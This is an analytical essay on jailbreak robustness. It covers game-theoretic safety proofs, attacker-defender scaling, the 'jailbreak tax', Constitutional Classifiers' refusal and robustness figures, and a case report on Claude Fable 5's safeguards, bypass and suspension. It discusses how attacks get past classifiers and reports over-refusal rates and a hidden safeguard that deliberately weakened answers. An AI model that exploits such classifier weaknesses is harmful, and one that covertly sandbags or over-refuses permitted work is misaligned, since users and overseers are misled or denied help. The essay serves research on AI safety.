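Liu et al. and Wen et al. each prove that the defender in their game is always safe at equilibrium. The theorems do not require the defender to be helpful as well. If they did, they would almost settle whether robustness reduces capability.

In the theorem behind Self-RedTeam, an unsafe answer scores −1 for the defender, a safe one scores zero or more, and a plain refusal scores exactly zero. The attacker tries to make the score as low as possible. The proof works by contradiction:

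1. Suppose that, at equilibrium, some prompt still gets an unsafe answer.
2. The attacker could send that prompt every time and hold the defender's score at −1. An attacker at equilibrium must do at least this well.
3. A defender that refused everything would score zero against the same attacker.
4. The defender would therefore gain by switching to refusing everything, which is impossible at equilibrium, so no such prompt exists.

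The proof relies on a useless defender that refuses every prompt, including harmless ones, and the theorem's conclusion also holds for that defender. Refusing everything can even be an equilibrium of this game. Suppose every refusal scores zero, and there is one harmful prompt to which no answer scores above zero. If the attacker always sends that prompt and the defender refuses everything, neither can do better by changing strategy. The attacker can't lower the score, because the defender would refuse any other prompt too. The defender can't raise it, because no answer to that prompt scores higher than a refusal.

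Liu and colleagues tested LLM-LAT, an earlier kind of adversarial training, for comparison. It made Llama's responses nearly always harmless, but the share of harmless XSTest prompts that Llama answered fell from 92% to 0.4%.

Their own training avoids this by penalising refusals of harmless requests. In an appendix, they treat this penalty as a rule that the defender must not refuse such requests, and argue that the theorem still applies. But the rule excludes the defender in step 3, so the proof needs a different one. An obvious candidate is a defender that refuses every harmful prompt and answers every harmless one safely. Assuming that it exists means assuming that perfect safety need not cause any over-refusal, which is the point in dispute.

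Wen and colleagues use a stricter kind of equilibrium, called subgame perfect, in which the defender must give the best available answer to every possible prompt, including those the attacker never sends. If a helpful answer to the soup question scores more than a refusal, refusing everything is no longer an equilibrium. They assume that every prompt has a safe reply, such as a refusal, that scores at least zero, and prove that every answer the defender might give at equilibrium then also scores at least zero. Their guarantee covers each answer, whereas they read the earlier theorem as covering only the average. Whether the defender is helpful still depends on the scores the developer chooses, and the theorem would hold even if those scores made refusal the best reply to every prompt.

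Both theorems also define safety by the score, which depends only on the prompt and the answer. They therefore don't resolve the earlier case of an honest user and a criminal who ask the same question about a software flaw. Suppose that helping an honest person scores 1, that helping a criminal scores −10, and that refusing scores 0. If a share q of the people asking are criminals, an answer scores on average

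(1 − q) − 10q = 1 − 11q.

The model should refuse everyone if more than one in eleven users are criminals, and answer everyone if fewer are. Refusing everyone denies honest users the help they need. Answering everyone helps some criminals, but the answer counts as safe because the average score is positive. At equilibrium, the defender may over-refuse, help criminals, or do each on different questions.

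Neither theorem shows that training will reach an equilibrium, as Liu and colleagues say explicitly. Wen and colleagues consider an exact equilibrium generally impossible to compute for large language models. Paulus and colleagues show that AdvGame has a single equilibrium, because it penalises both models for departing from their original behaviour, but they do not claim that the defender is always safe there. With such a penalty, the best defender makes bad answers rarer but never completely rules out an answer that the original model might have given.

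### Which side gains more from scale

Attackers and defenders can both use more computing, and the balance between them depends on how much each gains from it. *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (Howe et al., 2025) measured this for language models that sort text into categories. Without safety training, larger models were not consistently more robust. Larger models needed fewer examples but more computing to benefit from adversarial training. Attackers who used more computing succeeded steadily more often, even against models with adversarial training. For every model in the study, an increase in computing helped attackers more than the same increase helped defenders. The trend across model sizes suggested that defenders of much larger models might eventually gain the advantage, but this extrapolates beyond the models tested.

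The attacker's skill relative to the target may matter more than the attacker's budget. In *Capability-Based Scaling Laws for LLM Red-Teaming* (2025), Panfilov and colleagues had language models try to jailbreak one another in more than 500 pairings. More capable models were better attackers, and success dropped sharply once the target was more capable than the attacker. If this pattern continues, a developer with the most capable model has some protection from attackers who depend on weaker ones. That protection ends once attackers get a model of similar ability, and it doesn't apply to attacks that don't need a capable model.

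In OpenAI's tests on scenarios from a public competition, GPT-5.5 did about as well as human attackers when it could submit only one attempt without testing it. It did much better when it could try attacks on the target first. GPT-Red, a copy of GPT-5.5 that was then trained as an attacker, did better still. On ten other tasks, GPT-5.5 kept pace with GPT-Red on the easy ones but stopped making progress on the hard ones. GPT-Red also attacked an AI agent that ran a real vending machine in OpenAI's office, and achieved all three of its goals, including cutting the price of an expensive item to 50 cents.

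Wallace and colleagues caution that people may still find kinds of attack that GPT-Red would miss. But a program that attacks better than most people, and can work continuously, reduces the effort each attempt takes. In the two-dial example, which uses invented numbers, reducing that effort raised the chance of a breach even though the defender worked harder in response. Developers can use such programs before release, which gives them an advantage while outsiders have nothing comparable.

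### What a jailbreak costs the attacker

Getting past a safeguard is not much use to an attacker if the answer is wrong. Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, measured how much accuracy a model loses when someone jailbreaks it. They define the tax as

(normal accuracy − jailbroken accuracy) / normal accuracy,

counting only the attempts in which the model answered. If a model normally gets 80% of questions right and a jailbroken one gets 60%, the tax is 25%.

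"The Jailbreak Tax" tested whether jailbroken models answer less accurately. Because it is hard to check whether instructions for a weapon are correct, the study used harmless questions instead. It instructed or trained Llama models to refuse mathematics or biology questions, used eight kinds of jailbreak to get answers anyway, and marked the answers. The most damaging jailbreak reduced accuracy by up to 92%. In one test, a model that normally solved 94% of school mathematics problems solved only about 8% after being jailbroken. Other jailbreaks caused almost no loss, so the damage depended on the method and did not follow simply from getting past a refusal. Jailbreaks that got past refusals more often did not clearly cause larger or smaller losses in accuracy.

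Another experiment tested Claude 3.5 Haiku's own safeguards by rewording mathematics problems to sound criminal. The model refused most of them. Jailbreaks got it to answer, but its accuracy was up to 26% lower than on equally strange problems about harmless subjects such as unicorns.

The tax was no smaller for larger models in this study. It remained high for most jailbreaks on Llama models with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters. A year later, *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found the opposite in more capable models. It tested 28 jailbreaks on five Claude models, using five sets of biology questions. Experienced testers had developed most of the jailbreaks against real safeguards. For each jailbreak, the researchers tried ten ways of asking the question and kept the best score, as a determined attacker would.

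Haiku 4.5, the smallest model, lost an average of 33.1% of its accuracy (20.4 percentage points). Opus 4.6, the most capable, lost an average of 7.7% (7.1 percentage points) when it could reason for as long as possible. The strongest automated attack then known against the classifiers in public use got past them in at least 92% of tests and made Opus 4.6 lose only about 2% of its accuracy.

The two studies differ in their models, their jailbreaks and whether they use the best of ten scores, and any of these could explain why they disagree about the effect of model size. A model with more parameters is also not necessarily more capable. Many of the 28 jailbreaks make a request harder to understand, and Zhu and colleagues found that the weaker Claude models often failed to work out what the question was. If this difficulty is the main source of the jailbreak tax, the tax should shrink as models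 get better at understanding requests, whatever their size.

Even when a jailbreak lowers a model's accuracy, attackers can benefit from using a better model. A jailbroken Opus 4.6 scored higher on all five sets of questions than Sonnet 4.5, an earlier and less capable model, did without a jailbreak. An attacker who loses 8% of a much better model's accuracy has still gained from the upgrade. Zhu and colleagues therefore advise developers not to count on this loss of accuracy when arguing that a model is safe to release.

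The tax remains for some attacks. Most of the 28 jailbreaks rarely got past Anthropic's classifiers. Apart from the strongest one, the jailbreaks that got past most often reduced accuracy by between a tenth and a third. Better classifiers can therefore still push less skilled attackers towards methods that make the answers less accurate.

A jailbreak tax could keep the arms race cycling, as the cost of virulence did in the model of plants and fungi, but the best attacks now reduce a jailbroken model's capability so little that attackers have hardly any reason to give them up.

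Longer tasks may be an exception. Jailbreaks generally reduced performance more on questions that needed more reasoning, by an average of 21.8% on the set that needed the most and 12.0% on the set that needed the least. In a preliminary test, Zhu and colleagues gave an agentic biology task to a version of Opus 4.6 without the usual refusals, and some of the same jailbreaks reduced its performance by an average of 40%. An attacker who wants a model to complete a whole project may therefore still lose much of the model's performance, although nobody has yet shown whether this loss also shrinks as models improve.

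## Measurements of safeguards in public use

A developer whose model already has many users can measure how often a safeguard interrupts ordinary customers and how long skilled, paid attackers take to break it. Self-play experiments can't measure either of these. Anthropic has published both kinds of figure for several versions of one safeguard, so outsiders can check whether each gain in robustness came with more interruptions for users.

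### From the prototype to the 2025 version

In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) trained safety classifiers from a written list of rules, which Anthropic calls a constitution. The rules for chemical weapons, for example, allow high-school chemistry and forbid help with producing restricted chemicals. The researchers had a language model write many sample requests and answers that followed or broke the rules, and trained the classifiers on these. One classifier checks the user's request, and the other checks the answer as the main model writes it and can stop the answer at any point.

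Anthropic first built prototype classifiers to guard Claude 3.5 Sonnet against requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, and about 183 people spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more looking for one. To win, a jailbreak had to get answers to ten forbidden questions, each with at least half the detail that a model without safeguards would give, and none did. Many of the best entries scored well more by exploiting weaknesses in the automatic grader than by getting past the classifiers, and their answers contained little dangerous help. However, the prototype refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service, which is far too much for a commercial product.

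For the next version, Sharma and colleagues used smaller classifiers, more training data and a longer list of harmless topics, and reset the thresholds for blocking. Its refusal rate was 0.38 percentage points higher than that of the same model without classifiers, and it needed 23.7% more computing to run. Anthropic's announcement of the work, *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), reports that 4.4% of jailbreaks succeeded in an automated test, compared with 86% without classifiers.

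The drop from 44% to 0.38 points makes the improvement look larger than it was, because the second version covered only chemical weapons. When Sharma and colleagues applied the new methods to the prototype's wider range of subjects, the classifiers refused about 1.74% of traffic. They also stopped more of the attacks that testers had written for the prototype, but nobody had yet designed attacks for the new classifiers. The 0.38-point figure is also imprecise. It amounts to about 19 extra refusals in a sample of 5,000 conversations, and the difference was not statistically significant.

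In February 2025 Anthropic invited the public to attack a demonstration version. The 339 participants who got past at least one of its eight questions spent about 3,700 hours on it. No one had answers to all eight questions in the first five days, but four people did by the end of the seventh, and one of them had used a universal jailbreak. The task was easier than a real attack because participants found out at once whether an answer was good enough, and because Anthropic left the classifiers unchanged all week. In a product, it could have updated them or investigated the accounts that kept triggering them.

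A safeguard that sometimes fails may still protect against a long project. Sharma and colleagues illustrate this with a process of 50 steps, all of which must succeed. They assume that a full answer gives a 95% chance of completing a step and a half-detailed answer gives 50%. Without safeguards, the whole process succeeds about 8% of the time (0.95⁵⁰). Their most successful tester got full answers to six of the ten questions. If an attacker gets full answers at that rate and half-detailed ones otherwise, each step succeeds 77% of the time, and the whole process succeeds about twice in a million attempts. The calculation assumes that the steps are independent and that the attacker can't retry a failed step, so the real protection could be much smaller.

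### How two stages lowered the cost

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports that further testing of this design found attacks that exploited the separation between its two classifiers, one of which saw only the request and the other only the answer. The attacks made the model's answers worse. One cut Claude Opus 4's accuracy on graduate-level science questions from 74% to 49%, and another cut it to 32%, which are jailbreak taxes of about 34% and 57%. But because the loss differed so much between attacks, Cunningham and colleagues expected attackers to find others that degraded the answers less.

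Their remedy was an "exchange classifier", which reads the answer together with the request. It was more robust, but it needed 50% more computing than the two separate classifiers. They then brought the cost down by splitting the work:

1. A very cheap check reads every exchange as the model writes. It flags about one in eighteen.
2. A larger classifier reads only the flagged exchanges. The system combines the scores from both checks and blocks the answer if the result is too high.

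A false alarm at the first step uses only a little computing and the user never notices it, so the developer can set that step to flag traffic on slight suspicion. In an intermediate version, a small language model did the first check. It sent only about a tenth of the traffic onwards, but it accounted for 77% of the system's computing because it had to read everything.

The final version uses a linear probe for the first check. The main model computes a long list of numbers at each layer as it writes, and the probe takes a weighted sum of those numbers. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe on an open Google model with 27 billion parameters needs about 377,000 operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for a small separate classifier. The probe also makes somewhat different mistakes from the larger classifier, so the two together catch more than either does alone.

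| Version | Robustness | Traffic refused | Computing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prototype | No universal jailbreak in over 3,000 hours | 44% | High (no figure published) |
| 2025 version, chemical weapons only | 4.4% of automated jailbreaks succeeded | 0.38 points more than without classifiers | 23.7% on top of the model's own |
| Separate classifiers, retested | 13 high-risk vulnerabilities in 695,000 attempts (0.0187 per thousand) | 0.073% | Baseline for the rows below |
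| Exchange classifier | 2 in 226,000 (0.0089 per thousand) | 0.038% | 150% of baseline |
| Two stages, small language model first | 5 in 569,000 (0.0088 per thousand) | 0.036% | 28% of baseline |
| Two stages, probe first | 1 in 198,000 (0.0051 per thousand) | 0.050% | 3.5% of baseline |

A high-risk vulnerability is an attack that gets answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions, with each answer scoring at least half as high as the answer from a model without safeguards. The rate is the number of such attacks testers found per thousand attempts.

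One vulnerability is too few to estimate a rate reliably. If the final version had been as weak as the separate classifiers, testers would have found 3.7 vulnerabilities on average in 198,000 attempts, and they would have found one or none about 12% of the time. The three newer versions together had 8 vulnerabilities in 993,000 attempts, less than half the rate of the separate classifiers. This is better evidence that reading the request and answer together helps. Anthropic also changed the prizes and half of the questions partway through the series, so the rows don't all describe the same test.

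Testers spent over 1,700 hours on the final version without finding a universal jailbreak, but this does little to guarantee that none exists. Testers in the previous version's bounty programme found no jailbreak that got fully detailed answers to every question, yet experts outside the programme found universal jailbreaks, using considerable effort and automated tools. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, has since developed a fully automated attack that gets past classifiers in public use.

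The fall in refusals is also smaller than it first appears. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports a drop of 87%, from 0.38% to 0.05%. The drop is about a third when measured against the separate classifiers in the newer comparison, which refused 0.073% of real traffic. The final version refused slightly more than the two versions before it.

The saving in computing is much clearer. If the baseline adds about 23.7% to the computing needed to run a model, 3.5% of that is about 0.8%, which agrees with Anthropic's estimate of about 1%. In roughly a year, Anthropic greatly reduced the computing the safeguard needs and made it somewhat less likely to block harmless requests, and testers found it harder to break. This closely resembles compensatory evolution in bacteria. A stricter threshold still blocks more harmless requests, but better engineering improved the overall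 trade-off, so the safeguard's drawbacks in early 2025 were a poor guide to when the developer would have to stop strengthening it.

### What an average refusal rate hides

Refusals fall unevenly across users, so even a rate of 0.05%, or one request in 2,000, can be noticeable to some of them. When Sharma and colleagues ran the 2025 version on two sets of harmless chemistry questions, it blocked 1.5% of the easier set and 26% of the graduate-level set. They also tested it on 1,000 real conversations about chemistry. Claude itself refused 3.6% of them, and the classifiers blocked another 3.4%, about nine times the average increase across all traffic.

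If the 0.05% of requests that were refused all came from a subject that makes up 0.5% of requests, people working in that subject would have one request in ten refused. Cunningham and colleagues found that a probe on its own flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the separate classifiers did, but they published no refusal rates by subject for the finished system.

Larger classifiers blocked fewer harmless chemistry questions at the same level of robustness. Small classifiers therefore seem to block some harmless questions because they aren't capable enough to distinguish them from dangerous ones in advanced chemistry, and a developer can reduce these errors by spending more on computing. A larger classifier would not help where a legitimate researcher and an attacker need the same answer.

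Outsiders can't check any of the traffic figures, because only Anthropic sees the traffic. The rate for the final version comes from a month in which the classifiers ran in the background on conversations with Claude Sonnet 4.5. It counts every request the classifiers flagged, including any that were harmful, so the true rate of over-refusal could be lower. But the data leaves out chemists who had already given up and moved to another company's model. The figure applies only to classifiers for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It doesn't measure what security engineers lose to safeguards against hacking, or the effect of the wider safety margin that Anthropic later set for Fable 5.

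### Hours needed to break a model

The UK AI Security Institute has found universal jailbreaks in every system it has tested, but some now take far longer to find. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies (2025) compared two models released six months apart. The institute's team broke the first in about 10 minutes, using an attack that was already public. Breaking the second took more than seven hours, roughly 40 times as long.

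Davies calls time a rough measure, and it depends on the skill of one team. That team's attacks also became more sophisticated whenever defences improved, so the rise to seven hours may understate the gain in robustness. A less practised attacker might need weeks, or might wait for someone else to publish a method.

The 40-fold increase applies to requests about biological weapons, where developers have concentrated their efforts. On one model, the team needed about five hours to find a jailbreak for biological misuse and about 10 minutes for other kinds of harm. Times also differed between developers, with about 30 minutes for one company's latest model and five hours for another's.

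Some researchers had expected this problem to fade as models became clever enough to recognise a trick. Davies tested this by comparing models' robustness in a public attack competition with their scores on a difficult science test. More capable models tended to be more robust, but capability explained only about 10% of the variation in robustness (R² = 0.097). Davies attributes the large gains to targeted investment, such as separate classifiers and extra training. The institute draws the same conclusion in its written report, according to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds*. If they are right, a developer can't rely on greater capability to make its next model robust, and has to keep spending on robustness even when it doesn't make the product worse.

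Newer results suggest that hours of expert work can still be enough to develop a jailbreak. *GPT-5.6 SOL Jailbreaks and Agentic Cyber Risk*, an article by the security vendor Penligent about OpenAI's documentation for the model, reports that the institute found universal jailbreaks for hacking tasks in every round of testing before launch, some of which took only hours to develop. OpenAI reproduced the attacks and took measures against them. The jailbreaks worked on long tasks with software tools and didn't appear to lower the model's scores on public tests of hacking ability. This weakens the earlier suggestion that long projects might remain an exception to the shrinking jailbreak tax.

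### The price of a universal jailbreak

In *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026), the non-profit research group FAR.AI estimated the cost of an attack in dollars. The researchers collected 67 techniques, mostly from research papers and public forums, which can be combined in more than 100 million ways. They tried 1,000 random combinations and 500 chosen by an experienced tester. A combination counted as a universal jailbreak if it worked on at least 75% of the 72 harmful requests in any one of five subjects: chemical, biological, radiological/nuclear, explosive, and cyber. Most combinations failed an initial trial on eight requests per subject, so the researchers didn't have to run them on the full set.

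| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random combinations | Among 500 chosen by the tester | Cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 (SpaceXAI) | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google) | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic) | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000 |

The two low figures are averages. FAR.AI divided the money it spent on random combinations for each model by the number of universal jailbreaks it found. Its announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), gives an even lower figure of $24 for hacking, the subject where Grok's safeguards were weakest.

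An attacker needs only one jailbreak, however, and has to be sure that it works reliably. Timm and colleagues therefore also modelled someone who tries each combination on eight requests, drops it unless at least half succeed, tests the survivors on about a hundred requests, and stops at the first that passes. The expected cost is roughly

price per attempt × attempts per combination × combinations tried before one passes.

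The cost estimate is higher when the successful combinations were near-copies of each other, because an attacker is less likely to find one of ten versions of the same trick than one of ten different tricks. With this adjustment, the median cost across the five subjects was $164 for Grok and $393 for Gemini. An attacker who skipped the quick trial would pay $925 for Grok and about $3,300 for Gemini. The models ranked in the same order under every setting tested.

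The $14,000 figure is a statistical lower limit, because none of the combinations tested worked. If 1,000 random combinations all fail, for example, one can be 95% confident that fewer than about three in a thousand would work, so an attacker would have to try at least 333 on average to find one. Multiplying such a number by the cost of testing each combination gives the limit. A lucky attacker could pay less, and if no combination works, this method would fail however much the attacker spent.

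That limit applies only to people who search FAR.AI's collection at random with similar tools. Skill changes the price considerably, since about 6% of the random combinations worked universally on Grok, compared with 77% of the tester's choices. Timm and colleagues also left out attacks that adapt to the target's responses, which they describe as particularly effective against the most robust models. GPT-5.6 Sol's clean result therefore does not contradict the UK institute's discovery of universal jailbreaks in GPT-5.6 before launch.

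The automatic graders missed about 24% of the successful jailbreaks in a sample that people had checked, so the true counts for Grok and Gemini may be higher. The graders also didn't check whether the answers were correct. The leaderboard shows that two companies achieved much greater robustness than two others, but it doesn't show how much usefulness their users lost as a result, mainly because it doesn't measure how often each model refuses harmless requests.

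### Do attackers move to the weakest model?

With defences this uneven, an attacker could respond to one model's refusal by trying another. In terms of the geographic mosaic, attacks would concentrate on weakly defended models, and strongly defended ones could become coldspots, where developers have less reason to keep improving their defences. Burglars may similarly pass over a house with an alarm, though switching targets is easier for an attacker, who only has to open another browser tab.

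FAR.AI has measured how much defences vary, but has only conjectured how attackers respond. Timm and colleagues write that attackers "could potentially shop around", and according to the announcement, a refused attacker is likely to try several models. Neither claim is based on tracking real attackers. The leaderboard's own researchers did switch models in one small case. Proprietary models often refused to rate the harmful test requests, so the researchers used openly available ones instead.

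How much an attacker would gain by switching depends on the subject. The tester found no universal jailbreak for biology in Grok 4.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro, although both were easy to break in the other four subjects. Ten of the tester's combinations were universal jailbreaks for biology on the previous version of Grok, and none were on Grok 4.5, while the numbers in the other subjects stayed about the same or rose. Any hotspots here may be subjects within a model, because developers seem to strengthen safeguards one subject at a time.

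Openly released models give attackers a more lasting way around safeguards. Anyone can download a copy, and *Security Stress Test*, FAR.AI's study of the Chinese model DeepSeek-V4-Pro, points out that the developer can't repair copies already in circulation. The defences in those copies no longer improve, so a jailbreak that works once will keep working. Attackers can also alter the model to remove its safeguards. Even if hosted models became very robust, that wouldn't affect anyone who can get enough help from an open one.

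There is little sign so far that weaker models have reduced efforts to jailbreak strong ones. Anthropic raised its top reward from $15,000 to $35,000 between the prototype and the later versions, and the UK institute keeps attacking the best-defended systems. Developers had paid or invited nearly all the people behind the attacks on strong models described above, and such testing doesn't depend on whether criminals switch to weaker models. Attackers who want the most capable model also have reason to keep trying to jailbreak it, since a jailbroken strong model can outperform an unguarded weaker one.

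In FAR.AI's test, attacks that worked on weak models mostly didn't transfer to strong ones. Hundreds of the combinations worked universally on Grok, but none of them did on Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. A technique developed on an easy target may therefore be of little use on a hard one, at least if it isn't adapted.

Attacks strengthen a defence only if the developer learns about them. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) argue in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* that companies can usually fix a jailbreak once they know of it, but that researchers have no safe and reliable way to report one. A model's defences could therefore improve slowly even under constant attack.

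Finding out whether attackers switch to another company's model when one company strengthens its safeguards would require records of attempted misuse from before and after the change. Developers who monitor accounts already have some of this information. But an attacker who switches disappears from one company's records and appears in another's under a different name, so the companies would have to combine their data to distinguish attackers who switched from those who gave up.

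## A case report: the safeguards of Claude Fable 5, June to August 2026

Over about two months in summer 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 with unusually broad safeguards, withdrew it after a jailbreak, brought it back with an extra restriction, and then relaxed its rules on biology. Few defences have been attacked and then adjusted twice so publicly. However, most of the figures come from Anthropic, which had an interest in showing that the model was safe and its safeguards tolerable.

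### A wide margin at launch

Fable 5, released on June 9, uses the same underlying model as Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards. Anthropic gave Mythos 5 only to a small group of organisations that protect important software, through Project Glasswing. Fable's classifiers covered cybersecurity, biology, chemistry, and distillation (using one model's answers to train a competing model). When a classifier flagged a request, the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 answered it and the user saw a notice. Anthropic argued that this "fallback" was far better for users than a refusal.

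Anthropic made the biology classifier so broad because it no longer trusted a narrow one. With earlier models, it had blocked only a small set of questions connected with biological weapons. Before the launch, it tested whether models of Fable's class could predict how genetic changes would affect the shell of a virus used in gene therapy. The models did better than specialised protein models, without being trained for the task. The same skill could help someone design a dangerous virus.

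Anthropic's early figure of under 5% of sessions with a fallback can't be compared with the 0.05% of requests that its previous classifiers refused, because one session can contain many requests and Fable's classifiers covered more subjects. Security professionals could also trigger fallbacks in everyday work. Rob T. Lee of the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, told the trade publication CSO that Fable passed his routine incident response, detection and basic forensic tasks to Opus 4.8.

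After the model's return in July, Anthropic explained which cybersecurity requests it wanted to block:

- **Prohibited uses**, such as writing ransomware, help attackers far more than defenders. The classifiers should block all of them.
- **High-risk dual uses** include writing exploits and penetration testing, in which a client pays someone to break into its systems. The classifiers should block these too, until Anthropic can better identify trustworthy users.
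- **Low-risk dual uses** include finding vulnerabilities that other models can already find. The classifiers let many of these requests through but block a large fraction as a safety margin.
- **Benign uses** include debugging, log analysis and incident response. A block here is probably a false positive.

By these definitions, at least some of the fallbacks that Lee described were mistakes. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*, reports similar complaints from biology users, whose harmless requests triggered the safeguards and whose sessions sometimes stopped in the middle of a task. An interruption that ends a long task can waste much more than one answer. When Anthropic later ran Fable on OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, the model scored zero on every task that triggered a safeguard.

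The safeguards did well in tests before the launch. Participants in a bounty programme spent more than 1,000 hours without finding a universal jailbreak for hacking tasks. An outside company sent Fable single-turn harmful requests, with and without 30 publicly known jailbreaks, and Fable complied with none. But Anthropic acknowledged in the launch announcement that the UK AI Security Institute had made progress towards a universal jailbreak in a brief first test.

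### A safeguard that users could not see

Fable also had a safeguard against use in advanced AI development, such as building the systems that train large models. The safeguard deliberately made the model's answers worse without telling the user. Anthropic disclosed this in the system card, a 319-page safety document, and estimated that the safeguard would affect about 0.03% of traffic (Goldman, 2026, *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*).

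AI researchers objected within hours, mainly because users could not tell a weakened answer from a normal one. Some opposed the restriction itself. Jeremy Howard of the research group Fast AI complained that Anthropic would keep using its best model for AI research while sabotaging others who tried to do the same. By the next day, Anthropic had apologised and promised to make the safeguard visible. It then revised the system card to say that this safeguard no longer differed in nature from the others.

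The change replaced a hidden loss of accuracy with a block that users could see. Anthropic warned that users might get more false positives while it refined the classifiers to respond to new threats. It didn't explain why in detail, but visible blocks make a classifier easier to probe, because someone who sees one knows that the attempt failed and can immediately try different wording. Someone who gets a slightly worse answer may never realise that a safeguard was triggered. A visible safeguard may therefore need to block more borderline requests to be equally robust. Users would also notice mistakes that were previously hidden, so complaints could rise even without more mistakes.

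### The bypass and the suspension

On June 12, the US government ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, including Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. The government had learned of a report in which Amazon researchers got past Fable's safeguards. Fable had identified several software vulnerabilities for them and had written code that showed how to exploit one of them.

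Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* says that the government's letter cited national security without giving details, and that officials had described the evidence only verbally. That makes the government's reasoning hard to assess. The government could have argued that a narrow bypass found so soon after launch might lead to a broader one, especially as the UK institute had already made progress towards a universal jailbreak. If so, waiting for proof of serious harm would have been risky with a model that Anthropic itself considered too dangerous to release without safeguards.

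Anthropic replied that the bypass had given the researchers no special capability. It found that less capable models, including Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tested, even the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could also write the same demonstration. The company argued that if governments recalled models over jailbreaks this narrow, developers would have to stop releasing new models.

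These tests are good evidence that the answers in Amazon's report would have given attackers little they couldn't get elsewhere. They are weaker evidence about the technique, since a method that gets a model to reveal easy vulnerabilities might also work for hard ones. Anthropic said that the technique exposed no capabilities unique to its strongest models, but didn't say in its announcement how hard anyone had tried to extend it.

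Mythos 5, the less restricted model, came back first. On June 26, the government approved its return to a set of US organisations that operate and defend critical infrastructure (Poireault, 2026, *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*). The government lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

Fable's new classifier blocked the reported technique in more than 99% of cases. That figure covers only one technique, so it doesn't show how much harder Fable had become to jailbreak in other ways. The classifier also flagged more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging, though Anthropic didn't publish how many more. Government researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the old and new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, agreed that both were extraordinarily strong.

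If Anthropic was right about the bypass, programmers were interrupted more often to stop Fable giving answers that older models already gave. The harm prevented would hardly justify those interruptions on its own. But Anthropic could have lost its best product for several more weeks over another bypass, so it had a strong reason to block even a minor one.

### A scale for the severity of jailbreaks

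Part of the dispute arose because developers and governments had no agreed way to judge how serious a jailbreak was. Anthropic drafted a Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The scale scores each jailbreak on four criteria.

| Criterion | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Widely available tools can do the same | Expert-level results, or much faster work by experts |
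| Breadth | Works on a single vulnerability | Works on many targets and kinds of attack |
| Ease of weaponisation | Needs skilled prompting and many retries | Works on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | Takes months of specialist work, or a trusted researcher keeps it secret | Already public |

The total gives a provisional level from CJS-0 ("informational") to CJS-4 ("critical"), and each level is meant to be several times more serious than the last. Assessors can't lower the level, but they can raise it, for example if the developer has no quick fix or attackers could combine the jailbreak with others.

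A jailbreak that provides no capability gain is rated CJS-0, however easy it is to find or use. Amazon's bypass would get that rating if Anthropic's tests were representative of what the technique could do. A government that expected the technique to lead to something worse could reasonably disagree. The scale wouldn't settle the argument, because one side would be scoring the test results and the other what the technique might lead to.

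The capability gain also depends on what other tools can do at the time. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used logging software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that revealed the flaw then, when no other tool could find it, would have been serious. It would now score zero, because every security scanner detects the flaw. So as competing models improve, a developer can justify allowing more requests even if its classifiers are no harder to fool.

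### New rules for biology

On August 7, Anthropic replaced the biology classifier. Its classifiers learn what to block from training examples based on written rules. Anthropic spent several weeks rewriting those rules to describe harmless uses in detail, with advice from experts inside and outside the company. It then produced new training examples, retrained the classifier, and checked that the new version would still generally catch harmful requests and dual-use research.

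Previously, a question about a blood test, for example, was likely to trigger a fallback simply because it concerned biology. The new rules allowed everyday health questions, clinical work and biology lessons. In Anthropic's tests, biology-related fallbacks fell by about 85% across its products.

Professional biologists gained much less. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to a weaker model, by then Opus 5, and Anthropic said that Fable wasn't yet usable for professional biology research or drug development. Legitimate and dangerous work are hard to separate because they can involve the same steps. Scientists have to grow a pathogen to make a live vaccine against it, and they developed the blood-pressure drug captopril from toxic parts of snake venom. More detailed rules can distinguish a blood test from a weapon, but they can't be used to determine why someone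 wants to grow a virus.

In August, Anthropic applied the 85% figure to all biology-related fallbacks, but in September it applied the figure to harmless requests about elementary biology and medicine. An 85% fall in fallbacks on elementary questions would not show whether fallbacks on professional questions also fell.

Anthropic attributes the improvement to a classifier that distinguishes harmless requests from dual-use ones more accurately, which would resemble compensatory evolution in bacteria. But Anthropic's diagram also shows the boundary moving closer to dual-use content. This leaves a smaller safety margin, so an attacker who gets slightly past the new boundary could reach something more useful. Without robustness figures from before and after the change, outsiders can't tell how much of the improvement came from better classification and how much from the smaller margin.

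### Moving the cost to those without verification

Anthropic offers verified access to people, such as penetration testers, whose ordinary work looks dangerous. Anthropic says they differ from criminals in who they are and what authorisation they have, which a developer can check in advance.

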